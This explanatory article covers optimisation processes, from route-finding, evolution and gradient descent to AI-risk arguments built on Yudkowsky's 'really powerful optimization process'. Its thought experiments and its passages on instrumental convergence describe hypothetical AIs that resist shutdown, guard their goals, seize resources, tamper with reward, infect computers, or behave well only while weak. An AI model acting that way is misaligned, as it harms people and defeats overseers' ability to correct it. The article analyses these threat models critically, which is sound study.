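# Optimisation processes and the "really powerful optimisation process" in arguments about AI risk

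## What an optimisation process is

An optimisation process reliably brings about outcomes that rank high in some ordering and would be improbable without the process. The ordering can be almost anything. It might rank shorter routes above longer ones, won chess games above lost ones, or organisms that leave many descendants above those that leave few. The process need not have a mind. Mathematicians and engineers have long used "optimisation" for methods of finding the best option among many, and writers on artificial intelligence borrowed the word to discuss powerful machines without assuming that they think or feel as people do. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, began to call a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) a "Really Powerful Optimization Process". Much of the later debate about AI risk concerns whether that description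 fits and what would follow if it did.

*Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses Yudkowsky's stock example, a car. Almost none of the possible arrangements of the roughly 10^29 atoms in a Toyota Corolla would drive. Even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always leave the car without a working one. A working car is therefore evidence of a process that hit a very small target among the possible arrangements. The Corolla is heavily optimised but not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible. A process that hits a smaller target is stronger, and researchers usually express that strength in bits.

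### A delivery route

A van leaves a depot, visits four customers and comes back. The depot and customers A, B and C are at the corners of a rectangle, in that order. The sides from the depot to A and from B to C are 24 km long, and the other two sides are 14 km. Customer M is inside the rectangle, 15 km from the depot and from A, and 13 km from B and from C. If the direction of travel does not matter, the van has twelve possible round trips.

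Those twelve trips are the *search space*, the set of all candidates. The *objective* is the quantity by which a program ranks them, here the total length. A very simple program starts with any route, removes two legs of it, reconnects the loose ends the other way, and keeps the new route if it is shorter. It repeats this until no such swap helps. Specialists call the method 2-opt. One run might go like this:

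| Route | Length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Depot, M, A, C, B, depot | 109.6 km | The program starts here and finds a swap that uncrosses two diagonal legs |
| Depot, M, A, B, C, depot | 82 km | The program stops, because all five possible swaps make the route longer |
| Depot, A, B, M, C, depot | 78 km | The shortest route of the twelve, which the program never reaches |

The 82 km route is a *local optimum* because it is shorter than every route one swap away. The 78 km route is the *global optimum*, the shortest in the whole search space. Two swaps lead from one to the other, but the route in between is 90 km long, so a program that accepts only improvements stops at 82 km. Programmers get round this by restarting the search from several random routes, or by letting the program accept a worse route now and then.

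How strongly a process optimises depends on the problem as well as the method. A person could check all twelve candidates, so no clever method is needed. With twenty customers there are about 1.2 × 10^18 round trips, and a computer checking a million every second would need more than 38,000 years. Swapping does well in such cases. *Worst Case and Probabilistic Analysis of the 2-Opt Algorithm for the TSP* (Englert, Röglin and Vöcking, 2023) reports that on realistic maps it usually ends with a route within a few percent of the shortest length. But the paper also constructs maps on which swapping can be very slow. One with 160 stops allows 16,362 successive improvements before the program halts, and every sixteen further stops roughly double the number. The paper also cites earlier work on maps where the program can get stuck on routes many times longer than the best one.

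The objective also differs from what the delivery firm wants, which is to deliver parcels on time and at low cost while keeping its driver. Route length in kilometres is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for those aims. It works reasonably well most days, but if a clerk has mistyped a road's length as zero, the program will tend to settle on routes that use that road, because those routes score best.

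### Natural selection

Unlike the swapping program, natural selection had no programmer to write it or pick its objective. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, which are set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to inherit those differences from their parents. Philosophers have found edge cases for these conditions. In an ordinary case, wolves with longer legs catch more prey, starve less often and leave more cubs, which also have longer legs. Over enough generations, this process can turn a patch of light-sensitive cells into an eye.

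Natural selection can produce an eye without foresight, but the lack of foresight shows in the design. Yudkowsky's *An Alien God* (2007) uses the human retina as an example. Its light-sensitive cells sit behind the nerves that serve them, and the nerves have to pass back through the retina to reach the brain, which gives every human eye a blind spot. Some other animals have retinas the right way round. No single mutation could both turn the cells over and rewire the nerves, and a half-turned retina would leave its owner blind. This is the same problem as the 90 km route. An engineer can put up with a useless intermediate stage because she knows what comes after it, but natural selection works only on the organisms that exist now.

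Biologists call the quantity that plays the part of the objective "fitness". Most philosophers of biology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains, take it to be a disposition, like fragility. A very fit animal can die childless in a landslide, just as a fragile glass can go unbroken. This answers critics of Darwin who have long complained that "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true by definition and explains nothing. They would be right if fitness meant the number of offspring an animal happens to have, but it doesn't mean that, nor does it mean strength, health or merit. Even the expected number of offspring is not quite the right measure. A line of animals that has two young every year has the same average as a line that alternates between one and three, yet over any two years the steady line multiplies by four and the other only by three.

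Inclusive fitness, the most general version of the idea, counts the effects of an individual's behaviour on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. Altruism can then spread when the altruist's reproductive loss *c* is less than the relative's gain *b* multiplied by their relatedness *r*. For full siblings *r* is one half, so giving up one offspring can spread as a behaviour if it lets a sibling raise more than two extra.

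Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, describe the claim that organisms look designed to maximise fitness as an "incredibly useful approximation". Some biologists trust it less than others do. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that steady improvement depends on a stable environment, on the genetics of the trait and on how much chance interferes. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* recounts that average fitness can even fall under selection when the value of a trait depends on how common it is. For example, a taller tree takes light from its neighbours, so height spreads until every tree puts a lot of resources into its trunk and none gets more light than before. Natural selection is an optimisation process in the sense that it produces wings and eyes, which chance alone would practically never produce,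 but it has no goal and there is no single quantity that it always increases.

### Gradient descent and reinforcement learning

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called *parameters*. A modern language model has billions or more. Before training, the parameters are close to random and the network's output is useless. Developers choose a *loss*, a number that is high when the output is bad. For a language model learning from text, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next word.

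Gradient descent lowers the loss by small steps. For every parameter the computer works out the slope, meaning how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and then moves the parameter a little way in the downhill direction:

new value = old value − step size × slope

Suppose a toy network has one parameter *w* and the loss (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 0 the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With a step size of 0.1, *w* moves to 0.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step takes *w* to 1.08 and the loss to about 3.69, and further steps bring *w* arbitrarily close to 3. Real training adjusts all the parameters at once in the same way, usually using a small random batch of examples at each step. The search space is every possible setting of the parameters. Gradient descent calculates which direction to move the parameters, whereas the swapping program has to try a change to find out whether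 it helps. Like the swapping program, gradient descent is not guaranteed in general to reach the global optimum.

This works when developers can supply the right answer for each example. Often they cannot, but they can score an attempt after the fact: the program ran or crashed, the game ended in a win or a loss, a human rater preferred this reply to that one. Reinforcement learning uses such scores, called *rewards*. The network produces an attempt, the attempt receives a reward, and an update makes attempts like it more or less likely in future. A common version changes the parameters in proportion to

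(*R* − *b*) × ∇ log *p*

where *R* is the reward, *b* is a baseline such as the average reward, *p* is the probability the network gave to the attempt, and ∇ log *p* is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. Suppose a model writes two versions of a program. One passes the tests and earns 1, the other fails and earns 0, and the baseline is 0.5. The update makes the passing version more probable and the failing one less so. The method therefore still follows slopes. Reinforcement learning changes where the objective comes from.

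In both methods the objective is a proxy. Predicting the next word stands in for knowing the language and a good deal about the world, and passing the tests for correct software.

### The training process and the trained network

People use "the AI" to mean two different things, and much confusion in later debates comes from conflating them. The *training process* optimises the network's parameters, which nobody disputes, because developers built it to do so. The *trained network* is the result of that process. A low loss doesn't settle whether the network itself optimises anything when someone uses it. Many things, such as a Corolla or a delivery route, have been optimised but don't optimise anything themselves.

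Suppose a firm trains a network on a million solved maps until it can produce a short route for a new map straight away. The network might have learned to go round the outside and pick up each inner stop from the nearest side, a rule of thumb that gives the 78 km route on the map above. Or it might have learned to search, comparing candidate routes internally and outputting the one that scores best. The two networks could have the same loss on every training map. Researchers call a network that searches internally a *learned optimiser*, or mesa-optimiser, and the score it uses may differ from the firm's. If the shortest routes in the training maps also happened to have the fewest left turns, a network that searched for routes with the fewest left turns would have done just as well in training. The difference would appear only on a map where the shortest route didn't have the fewest left turns.

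Evolution is the usual precedent. Natural selection selected human ancestors only for inclusive fitness, yet humans do not try to maximise it. They like sugar and fat because calories were scarce for their ancestors, and they invented condoms, which prevent conception. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky described this as a failure of transmission, in which the criterion that shaped human minds did not become their aim.

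How much this shows about AI is disputed. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope objects that AI training has a different structure from evolution. Evolution adjusts genes, and each new brain then starts learning from scratch and goes through billions of learning steps of its own. Death wipes out the result before evolution takes its next step. Developers do not train neural networks this way. Pope is arguing against forecasts of a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, and his point seems right as an objection to careless use of the analogy. But the distinction between a process and its product does not depend on the analogy with evolution, since it also holds for the route network.

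### What an agent adds

An *agent* is a system that takes in information about its surroundings, predicts what its possible actions would do, and chooses one for its expected effects. A human dispatcher is an agent: when she hears that a bridge has closed, she works out how late the van would be by each remaining road and phones the driver. The swapping program compares routes only as rows of numbers. It doesn't send vans anywhere, and if its map is out of date, it will keep recommending routes over the closed bridge. The line between the two is not sharp, though. If the program received live traffic reports and could instruct the drivers, it would be something like a simple agent, even though its method of search would be the same.

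Natural selection involves no prediction, and every trial takes place in a real population of organisms. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky contrasted the blindness of natural selection with the lookahead of intelligence, and complained about people who lump the two together as "evolutionary". He still called both optimisation processes, and most writers on AI risk have followed him in treating agents as one kind of optimisation process among others. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a guide from a group that works on the theory of agents, says this explicitly and adds that agents seem especially dangerous because they are trying to bring about their effects, unlike a ball rolling into a valley. It also acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on a definition of optimisation, and there are now several competing formal definitions.

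Prediction and choice let a system reach a better solution even when the steps towards it are worse than the current one, and deal with obstacles that nobody had listed in advance. Muehlhauser (2012), following Yudkowsky, defined intelligence as an agent's capacity for efficient optimisation across many domains, according to its preferences. On that definition, people are the strongest general optimisers on Earth so far, as cities, crops and power stations show. A system that could steer events only weakly would do little good or harm, as Yudkowsky argued in *Optimization*, but one that could steer them strongly might do a great deal of either, whether or not anyone called it intelligent.

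## 2004 to 2012: Why the phrase was coined, and the argument built on it

In 2004 Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He hoped to build what he called Friendly AI, a superintelligence that would act for humanity's good. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that such a machine should aim, roughly, at whatever humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. On the first page he explains that he still writes "Artificial Intelligence" and "superintelligence", although "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

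The same page gives an example of what he feared. Suppose developers train an AI to make humans smile, as a proxy for making them happy. The AI might end up with a target that a microscopic picture of a smile satisfies as well as a real face does. Microscopic smiles take far less matter than people do, so a machine able to rearrange the solar system would score highest by filling it with tiny smiley faces. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stands for under strong optimisation. Another AI on that page tries to maximise the total from a "reward button" that users press when the AI pleases them, and it may fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of that number.

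Nobody in these examples is hostile. Yudkowsky remarked that if al-Qaeda programmers wrote a superintelligence, the solar system would end up full of tiny copies of the Qur'an. He worried more about well-intentioned university researchers, because they were much more likely to build one first and he expected the same outcome.

Twice he added that a Really Powerful Optimization Process "is not a god". He first said this when explaining that he didn't want humanity to turn its destiny over to an external god, even a kind one. He said it again when answering readers who asked where the machine would get its power, and continued that it "could tear apart a god like tinfoil". He expected such a machine to have enormous power but no moral authority. If it did something he disagreed with, he wrote, he would be under no obligation to change his mind.

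### What the name leaves out

People tend to imagine a person when they hear the word "intelligence". In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists found the woman attractive and never asked whether a giant insect would. Bostrom thinks people are even more likely to misjudge an AI than an alien. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

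Yudkowsky had seen the same mistake in proposals to give an AI a short moral code. He complained in 2004 that people imagine how an attentive human student would interpret the Ten Commandments and assume that a machine would interpret them the same way. But the student already shares many feelings and assumptions with the teacher.

The new name was also meant to dispel the idea that a superintelligence would resent its makers or want to take their place. Davis first wrote in *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, a reference entry for the forum LessWrong, that a nonsentient AI without human traits "isn't a successor-species to humanity, or a God to rule us all", but simply a powerful device. The later version on the LessWrong Wiki, *Really powerful optimization process*, states more cautiously that such an AI "could theoretically still be a very powerful device". The later wording is better,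 because renaming superintelligence cannot show that a real one would lack human traits or consciousness.

Yudkowsky treated the absence of consciousness partly as something for engineers to achieve. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* already discusses a machine that predicts people by simulating them in such detail that the simulations become people themselves. He suggested that the machine might have to use less accurate predictions. In *Nonsentient Optimizers* (2008), he looked for a way to tell that something is definitely not a person. Developers could then make sure that a machine's models contained no conscious minds, and perhaps that the machine itself was not conscious either. He considered creating a new intelligent species a grave ethical responsibility and wanted to avoid taking it on by accident.

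Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, went further and stopped using the word "intelligence" for such machines. They point out that researchers have many competing definitions of it and that the public attaches pleasant associations to it. In the psychological studies they cite, people think of the intelligent as socially competent, careful and less likely to be dishonest. These associations can mislead specialists too. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may turn out more moral than humans, and cited as partial evidence that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that whatever explains this in humans, such as the structure of human brains and societies, need not exist in a machine.

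"Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" (2012) proposes the term "machine superoptimizer" in place of "machine superintelligence", for a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. If such a machine aims to maximise the number of paperclips, its skill gives no reason to expect it to be honest, decide that it has made enough, or listen to a moral argument. The machine also need not be conscious.

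### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a strong optimiser that has no mind. This device, the Outcome Pump, contains a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the user asks for heads and then tosses a coin, the coin lands heads, because time resets whenever it lands tails. The Pump doesn't predict anything or compare plans. It works within the laws of physics, and if the user asks for something too improbable, it breaks down before the outcome occurs.

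The user can also give each outcome its own reset probability. The chance of an outcome is then proportional to

ordinary probability × (1 − reset probability)

If the time machine resets 99% of the time after heads and 1% of the time after tails, the odds are 99 to 1 that a fair coin ends up tails. Someone who used the time machine with a machine that pays out unpredictable sums of money could make a reset less likely for larger sums. They would then tend to get a very large sum without knowing the largest one possible.

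In the story, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building with his mother trapped inside. The Pump doesn't take instructions in English, but it can identify her from a photograph and measure her distance from the building's centre. He sets it so that a reset becomes less likely the further away she gets. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, quickly increasing that distance.

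Some invented numbers show how an unlikely disaster can become the likely result:

| Outcome | Ordinary probability | Chance of no reset | Probability with the Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | about 99% | 1 in 10 billion | about 1% |
| A neighbour carries her 20 metres away | 1% | 1 in 10 million | about 9% |
| An explosion throws her 150 metres | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | about 90% |

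The explosion starts out ten thousand times less likely than the rescue, but the setting favours it by a factor of a hundred thousand.

Yudkowsky then tries patching the wish. If the user forbids explosions, his mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each patch rules out one bad outcome and leaves others possible, because the user wants far more than distance. He wants his mother alive, unburnt, not traumatised and still in touch with her friends, and he would accept the death of the family dog to save her but probably not a stranger's. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

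That conclusion is too strong for some settings of the Pump. Suppose it resets time if and only if the mother is still inside. With the numbers in the table, the neighbour would then rescue her about 9,999 times in 10,000, because that is by far the most common way for her to leave. If a wish is modest and often comes true anyway, the Pump will mostly grant it in an ordinary way. The wish becomes dangerous when the Pump selects for an extreme distance from the building, or when the ordinary ways of leaving it are bad.

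The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, which the user can press if he hates the result. To prevent such results, the makers have set a reset probability of nearly 1 for any history in which he presses it. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him. The makers wanted him to have no reason to press the button, but they specified only that he doesn't press it, and his death also meets that condition.

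In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as evidence that he had once expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He pointed out that the essay makes a claim about how much information it takes to describe what people value, and isn't about an AI. A machine could predict human judgements very well and still aim at something else. The note is relevant to the objection that a machine's grasp of ordinary requests refutes the essay. However, a machine that understands people would make it easier for developers to describe what they want.

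### The stamp collecting device

The Outcome Pump relies on impossible physics, but the computer scientist Nick Hay proposed a thought experiment that relies only on prediction. The Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Nick J. Hay, M.S* reproduces it. A stamp collector builds a device that will run for one year and can send and receive packets of data over the internet. For every possible sequence of packets it could send, the device uses a model of the universe to predict the final state of the world and counts the stamps collected. It then sends the sequence that leads to the most stamps.

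That sequence would include much more than bids at online auctions. For example, the device could infect other computers to get more stamps. Hay imagines readers asking whether the device would realise that the collector never meant this, or be satisfied with 170,000 stamps. He answers that everyone can see the complete design, and it has no step at which the device asks itself anything. "It doesn't think at all," he writes. "It simply selects the output maximizing the number of stamps."

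No one could build the device as described. A single packet of 1,500 bytes, a common maximum on computer networks, can have about 10^3,612 different contents, so no computer could check them all. A practical version would need shortcuts, which might make it behave differently. The claim that the device "doesn't think at all" is also questionable, because to predict how an auctioneer would reply to an email, the model would have to capture a good deal of how people think. Still, Hay shows that a system can plan ingeniously on a scale that would look like ambition in a person, even though no step in its design corresponds to ambition.

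Unlike the Outcome Pump, Hay's device makes predictions and plans, and it chooses what to send based on the predicted effects. It therefore counts as an agent in the sense of the previous section, even though it is nothing like a person.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case that Yudkowsky and others built on these ideas has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine could become far better than people at reaching whatever target it has.
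2. Its target could be almost anything.
3. Most possible targets leave out most of what people value.
4. The same means, such as resources and continued operation, serve most targets.
5. So a very strong optimiser with a carelessly chosen target is dangerous by default, even if it has no hostility towards anyone.

When the economist Bryan Caplan later doubted the danger, Yudkowsky gave him a similar list of numbered statements and asked which ones he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first statement, on orthogonality, too full of jargon to judge.

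**Great power to reach targets.** The usual support for this premise is the intelligence explosion, which Muehlhauser and Helm trace to the statistician I. J. Good. A machine that is good at designing machines could improve its own design, the improved version could do so again, and repeating this might produce a machine far above human ability. There is also no obvious reason why human brains should be the best possible optimisers. But neither point shows that anyone will build such a machine, or how fast it would improve. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* offers little further support. When asked where the power would come from, Yudkowsky gave the line about tinfoil and links to two other texts.

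The philosopher Colin Allen complained about this in a reply printed with Yudkowsky's chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012). As Allen read him, Yudkowsky reduced the problem to choosing a powerful enough optimisation process and giving it an appropriate target, which Allen compared to telling an investor to buy low and sell high. He objected that engineers start from existing designs and improve them through cycles of testing, while Yudkowsky had jumped to a superhuman machine without explaining how anyone would build one. Allen thought the path of development mattered because an AI that grew out of self-driving cars might pose different risks from one that grew out of military robots.

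**Orthogonality.** Bostrom calls the second premise the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends, and he claims that more or less any level of it could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

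The main opposing view is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right and act on it. Yudkowsky once believed something like this. He writes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that at sixteen he was mistaken about how morality works, and so thought he only had to build a powerful self-improving optimisation process and "wave it cheerily on its way". He did not admit the problem until he was twenty.

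Bostrom's defence begins with David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and still not be motivated to act on it. Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume, because even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. He also suggests that it might be an "optimization process" so alien that it has nothing resembling human beliefs and desires.

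Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because the man could still be superb at planning, and skill at planning is what makes a machine powerful.

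In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky similarly argues that for almost any logically consistent property, some possible mind has it. Hay's device illustrates this. If its designer replaced the line that counts stamps with one that counts paperclips or healthy children, the rest of the machine would work as before, although healthy children would be much harder to define.

Orthogonality is therefore well supported as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't establish what is likely or which goals developers will produce with the methods they use. Bostrom states in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it is easy in practice to give a machine any goal one likes, including a good one.

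**What most targets leave out.** To argue for the third premise, Yudkowsky supposes that what a person values is the sum of many parts, U1(x) + U2(x) + U3(x) and so on, where x is a possible future. He imagines 245 parts, to stand for the hundreds of drives in human psychology. A designer who writes ten commandments captures at best rough copies of the first ten. A strong optimiser then maximises these copies without regard to the other 235 parts. If the ten include safety but not liberty, the result could be a world in which machines keep everyone from harm by letting them do almost nothing. Yudkowsky admits that human values don't really take the form of such a sum.

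Muehlhauser and Helm test the premise on moral theories that philosophers have developed over centuries. They imagine a Golem Genie, named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told, which will enforce one set of moral principles throughout the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one blissful experience. If told to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy people's desires, it might rewire them to want only to lie on the ground. Systems of rules do no better, because rules can conflict or fail to cover a case.

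These examples make it very plausible that short descriptions of human values leave out important things. They show less about ordinary tasks. The target of a parcel-sorting machine omits nearly everything people care about, but nobody worries about the machine because it can't affect most of those things. An incomplete target leads to catastrophe only if pursuing it gives the machine a reason to interfere with what the target omits.

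**Instrumental convergence.** The fourth premise supplies such a reason. Yudkowsky had part of the idea by 2004, when he recalled realising that a self-modifying machine with a fixed goal "won't let anyone tamper with" that goal. The first well-known treatment was *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, clarify their goals and behave roughly like the rational agents of economic theory. He called these tendencies "drives" because they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

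Bostrom found the word misleading, since it suggests an urge that a machine feels and might resist. Most people with an income find it useful to file a tax return, he points out, whatever else they want from life, but nobody has a drive to do so. He preferred to speak of instrumental values, which are things worth having for the sake of something else. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some of them would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five, and is careful about the exceptions:

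| Means | Why it would help a machine that calculates digits of pi | When it might not help |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | A machine that no longer runs calculates no more digits | An exact copy can carry on the work |
| Keeping its goal | A future version with another goal would stop calculating | Others will only make a deal with it if it changes its goal |
| Becoming more intelligent | It would find faster methods | Reliable expert advice is already available |
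| Better technology | The same energy would yield more digits | Developing the technology costs more than it saves |
| More resources | More matter and energy would mean more computers | Rivals already hold the resources, or it cannot use them cheaply |

A machine's pursuit of resources is the most direct danger to people, because people live among those resources and are themselves made of matter it could use. Bostrom adds that people might threaten the machine, for example by trying to switch it off. A machine that depends on people would have reason to cooperate with them, but only while cooperation served its goal better than getting rid of them. He therefore warns against trusting a machine because it behaved well while it was weak.

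A modest goal may be unsafe too. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips, but which can never be quite certain that it counted them correctly. Suppose success is worth 1, the chance of a mistake after the first count is 1 in 1,000, and each further check cuts the remaining chance to a tenth. The next check raises the expected score by 0.0009, the one after that by 0.00009, and later checks by ever smaller amounts that never reach zero. A machine that maximises expected success will therefore keep checking, and keep acquiring resources for more checks, as long as checking carries no penalty and it has nothing better to do. If its designers had subtracted 0.0001 from its score for each check, it would stop after one further check, so the safety of a limited goal can depend on a small design detail.

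### Where the weight falls

The argument depends mostly on instrumental convergence. Without it, a machine that aims at stamps or paperclips would usually do little worse than waste its buyer's money, since indifference to people gives it no reason to interfere with them. Allen notes that Yudkowsky himself warned against the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", the mistake of supposing that a powerful intelligence will do something because it could. Convergence is meant to explain why so many different machines would in fact take what people need.

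The support for the fourth premise up to 2012 was informal. Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned about what would be useful to an agent with a given goal, and gave examples. (A theorem about power-seeking followed in 2021.) Bostrom also allowed some large exceptions. An agent may find that gathering resources isn't worth the trouble if it has no easy way to gather and use them, or if it competes with others as powerful as itself. His strongest claims concern a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition. The reasoning is persuasive for such a machine, but much weaker for one only somewhat more capable than people, which can be caught and punished and has much to gain from trade. The fourth premise therefore depends heavily on how powerful the machine is assumed to be in the first.

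The premises also do not fully support the words "by default". Giving an unopposed superintelligence a goal picked at random from all possible goals would very probably have terrible results, but developers do not pick goals at random. They test their systems and try to fix what they dislike. A defender can reply that tests on a weak machine may reveal little about a strong one, and that small errors in the target matter more as the machine gets stronger. That may be right, but it is a claim about engineering, which nobody can establish by counting possible minds. The argument was controversial even among people close to the Singularity Institute. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and one of its advisers, published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) after people influenced by the Institute had criticised his own AI project.

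### Does the phrase assume its conclusion?

In 2012, commenters on LessWrong argued about whether "really powerful optimization process" was a fair name. One compared using it to calling the Moon a giant ball of Gouda during a debate about whether the Moon is made of cheese. Others replied that one can introduce a concept without claiming that anything fits it. They added that "artificial intelligence" also carries assumptions, so it would be odd to object to only one of the names.

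Another commenter made a more technical objection. A program can improve the shape of an aircraft wing by running a fluid simulator a huge number of times. It is an optimiser, but it optimises something inside the computer. To do the same for part of the real world, it would need a model of that world, a way to connect the model to real objects, and a goal defined in terms of those objects. The commenter thought such goals enormously difficult to define, and complained that talk of powerful optimisation processes ignores these requirements and makes people picture a machine that reshapes its surroundings to reach a result fixed in advance. In the commenter's view, that describes the AI they fear, but hardly anything that people normally call intelligent. The counterexamples given were the ancient Egyptians, who were not working towards a predetermined result, and circuit-design software,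 which does not rearrange its environment.

The same commenter pointed out that visible effects are a poor guide to intelligence. If two agents differ only in speed, and both want to get something done while disturbing the world as little as possible, the faster one can examine more plans and so may well leave fewer traces.

The person who replied at greatest length preferred "optimizer" for the opposite reason, that it covers more. The replier thought that all intelligences are probably optimisers but some optimisers may not be intelligences, and that much of what people want to say about intelligence is also true of optimisers generally, including harmless ones. The replier also denied having defined intelligence, and agreed that it is useful to distinguish between systems that use a model of the world and systems that don't. The commenter then complained that people usually restate each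 other's words to twist them, and the replier, irritated by the suspicion, ended the exchange.

The replier is right about the word under the previous section's definition. The van's route program is an optimisation process and has no goal about the outside world. But the objection succeeds against the argument as people often present it, because the four premises don't specify what kind of target the machine has. Muehlhauser and Helm saw this issue and explained in a footnote that they meant a future design that assigns value to states of the world, not the reinforcement learning systems of their day, whose only goal was to maximise expected reward. They thought one of those reinforcement learning systems might tamper with its own reward signal and might never become superintelligent.

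A machine whose goal concerns only something inside its computer could still endanger the rest of the world. In Yudkowsky's 2004 example, the reward-button machine's only goal is a larger number, but it fills the solar system because a larger number takes more memory to store. On this point, Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about reward-seeking machines than Muehlhauser and Helm were in 2012.

*The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) also argues that a machine can have a goal about the outside world, even though it only ever consults its own internal records. Its example is a robot that collects stamps. The robot uses its senses to build a model of the world, predicts what each action would lead to, and takes the action with the most predicted stamps. If altering a counter in its memory would not produce any stamps, the robot ranks that action low, so it is not maximising the counter, as one might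 think. The argument holds for a robot built this way, but it doesn't show that developers will build one.

A machine's options matter as much as its goal. The route program compares only routes, so however hard it searches, it will never buy a second computer to search faster. Hay's device compares every message it could send over the internet, including orders, bribes and computer viruses. If the same stamp-counting rule ranked only the lots in an auction catalogue, it would produce a list. The argument therefore also assumes that the machine's options include actions with large effects on the world. Designers of oracle AI, which would only answer questions, hope to make that assumption false.

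## 2008 to 2023: Measuring optimisation in bits

The argument about superintelligence concerns very strong optimisers, so it helps to have some way of measuring strength. Yudkowsky proposed one in October 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes according to the preferences of the process, and a way of measuring the space of outcomes, which in simple cases just means counting them. Optimisation power is then

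log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely outcomes, and 8 of them are at least as good as the one a process brought about, counting that one. Dividing 1,000 by 8 gives 125, and the base-two logarithm of 125 is just under 7, so the process exerted about 7 bits of optimisation. Each additional bit halves the number of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Someone drawing outcomes at random would need 125 draws on average to do as well as this process did.

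Bits add up across unrelated tasks. If a process hits a target covering one quarter of the possibilities in one task (2 bits) and one eighth in another (3 bits), it has hit a target covering one thirty-second of the combined possibilities (5 bits). Yudkowsky had already used the unit in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which counts a choice among three tries as 1.6 bits of influence.

If some outcomes are likelier than others, counting isn't enough, and the formula becomes

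−log₂ P(an outcome at least as good, in the absence of the process)

The probabilities in this version form the *baseline*.

The formula resembles the one for entropy in physics, and Yudkowsky related the two with an example. One setting of a switch saves the world and the other destroys it, and nobody knows the current setting. Someone who forces the switch to the good setting gains one bit. The second law of thermodynamics requires them to release one bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat, but nobody cares about the photon. Things can therefore get better even though total entropy never falls, because people care about some parts of the world much more than others.

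### Bits and intelligence

The economist Robin Hanson commented under the post that wealth and power also let people reach improbable goals, so it was unclear what set intelligence apart. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with bits in an arbitrary domain. The next day he gave the definition that Muehlhauser later adopted, "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also accounts for how many kinds of problem a system can handle and what resources it uses.

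Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, shows why Yudkowsky wanted the extra conditions. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that only one legal move in 32 is good enough at each of 40 turns. A player moving at random would choose a good move every time with a probability of 1 in 2^200, so the win represents 200 bits of optimisation. But Deep Blue could only choose chess moves. Yudkowsky pointed out that if the rules had allowed any means of winning, Kasparov could have kicked the computer off the table. This would have taken very little optimisation, but Deep Blue had no model of tables or feet and could not have stopped him.

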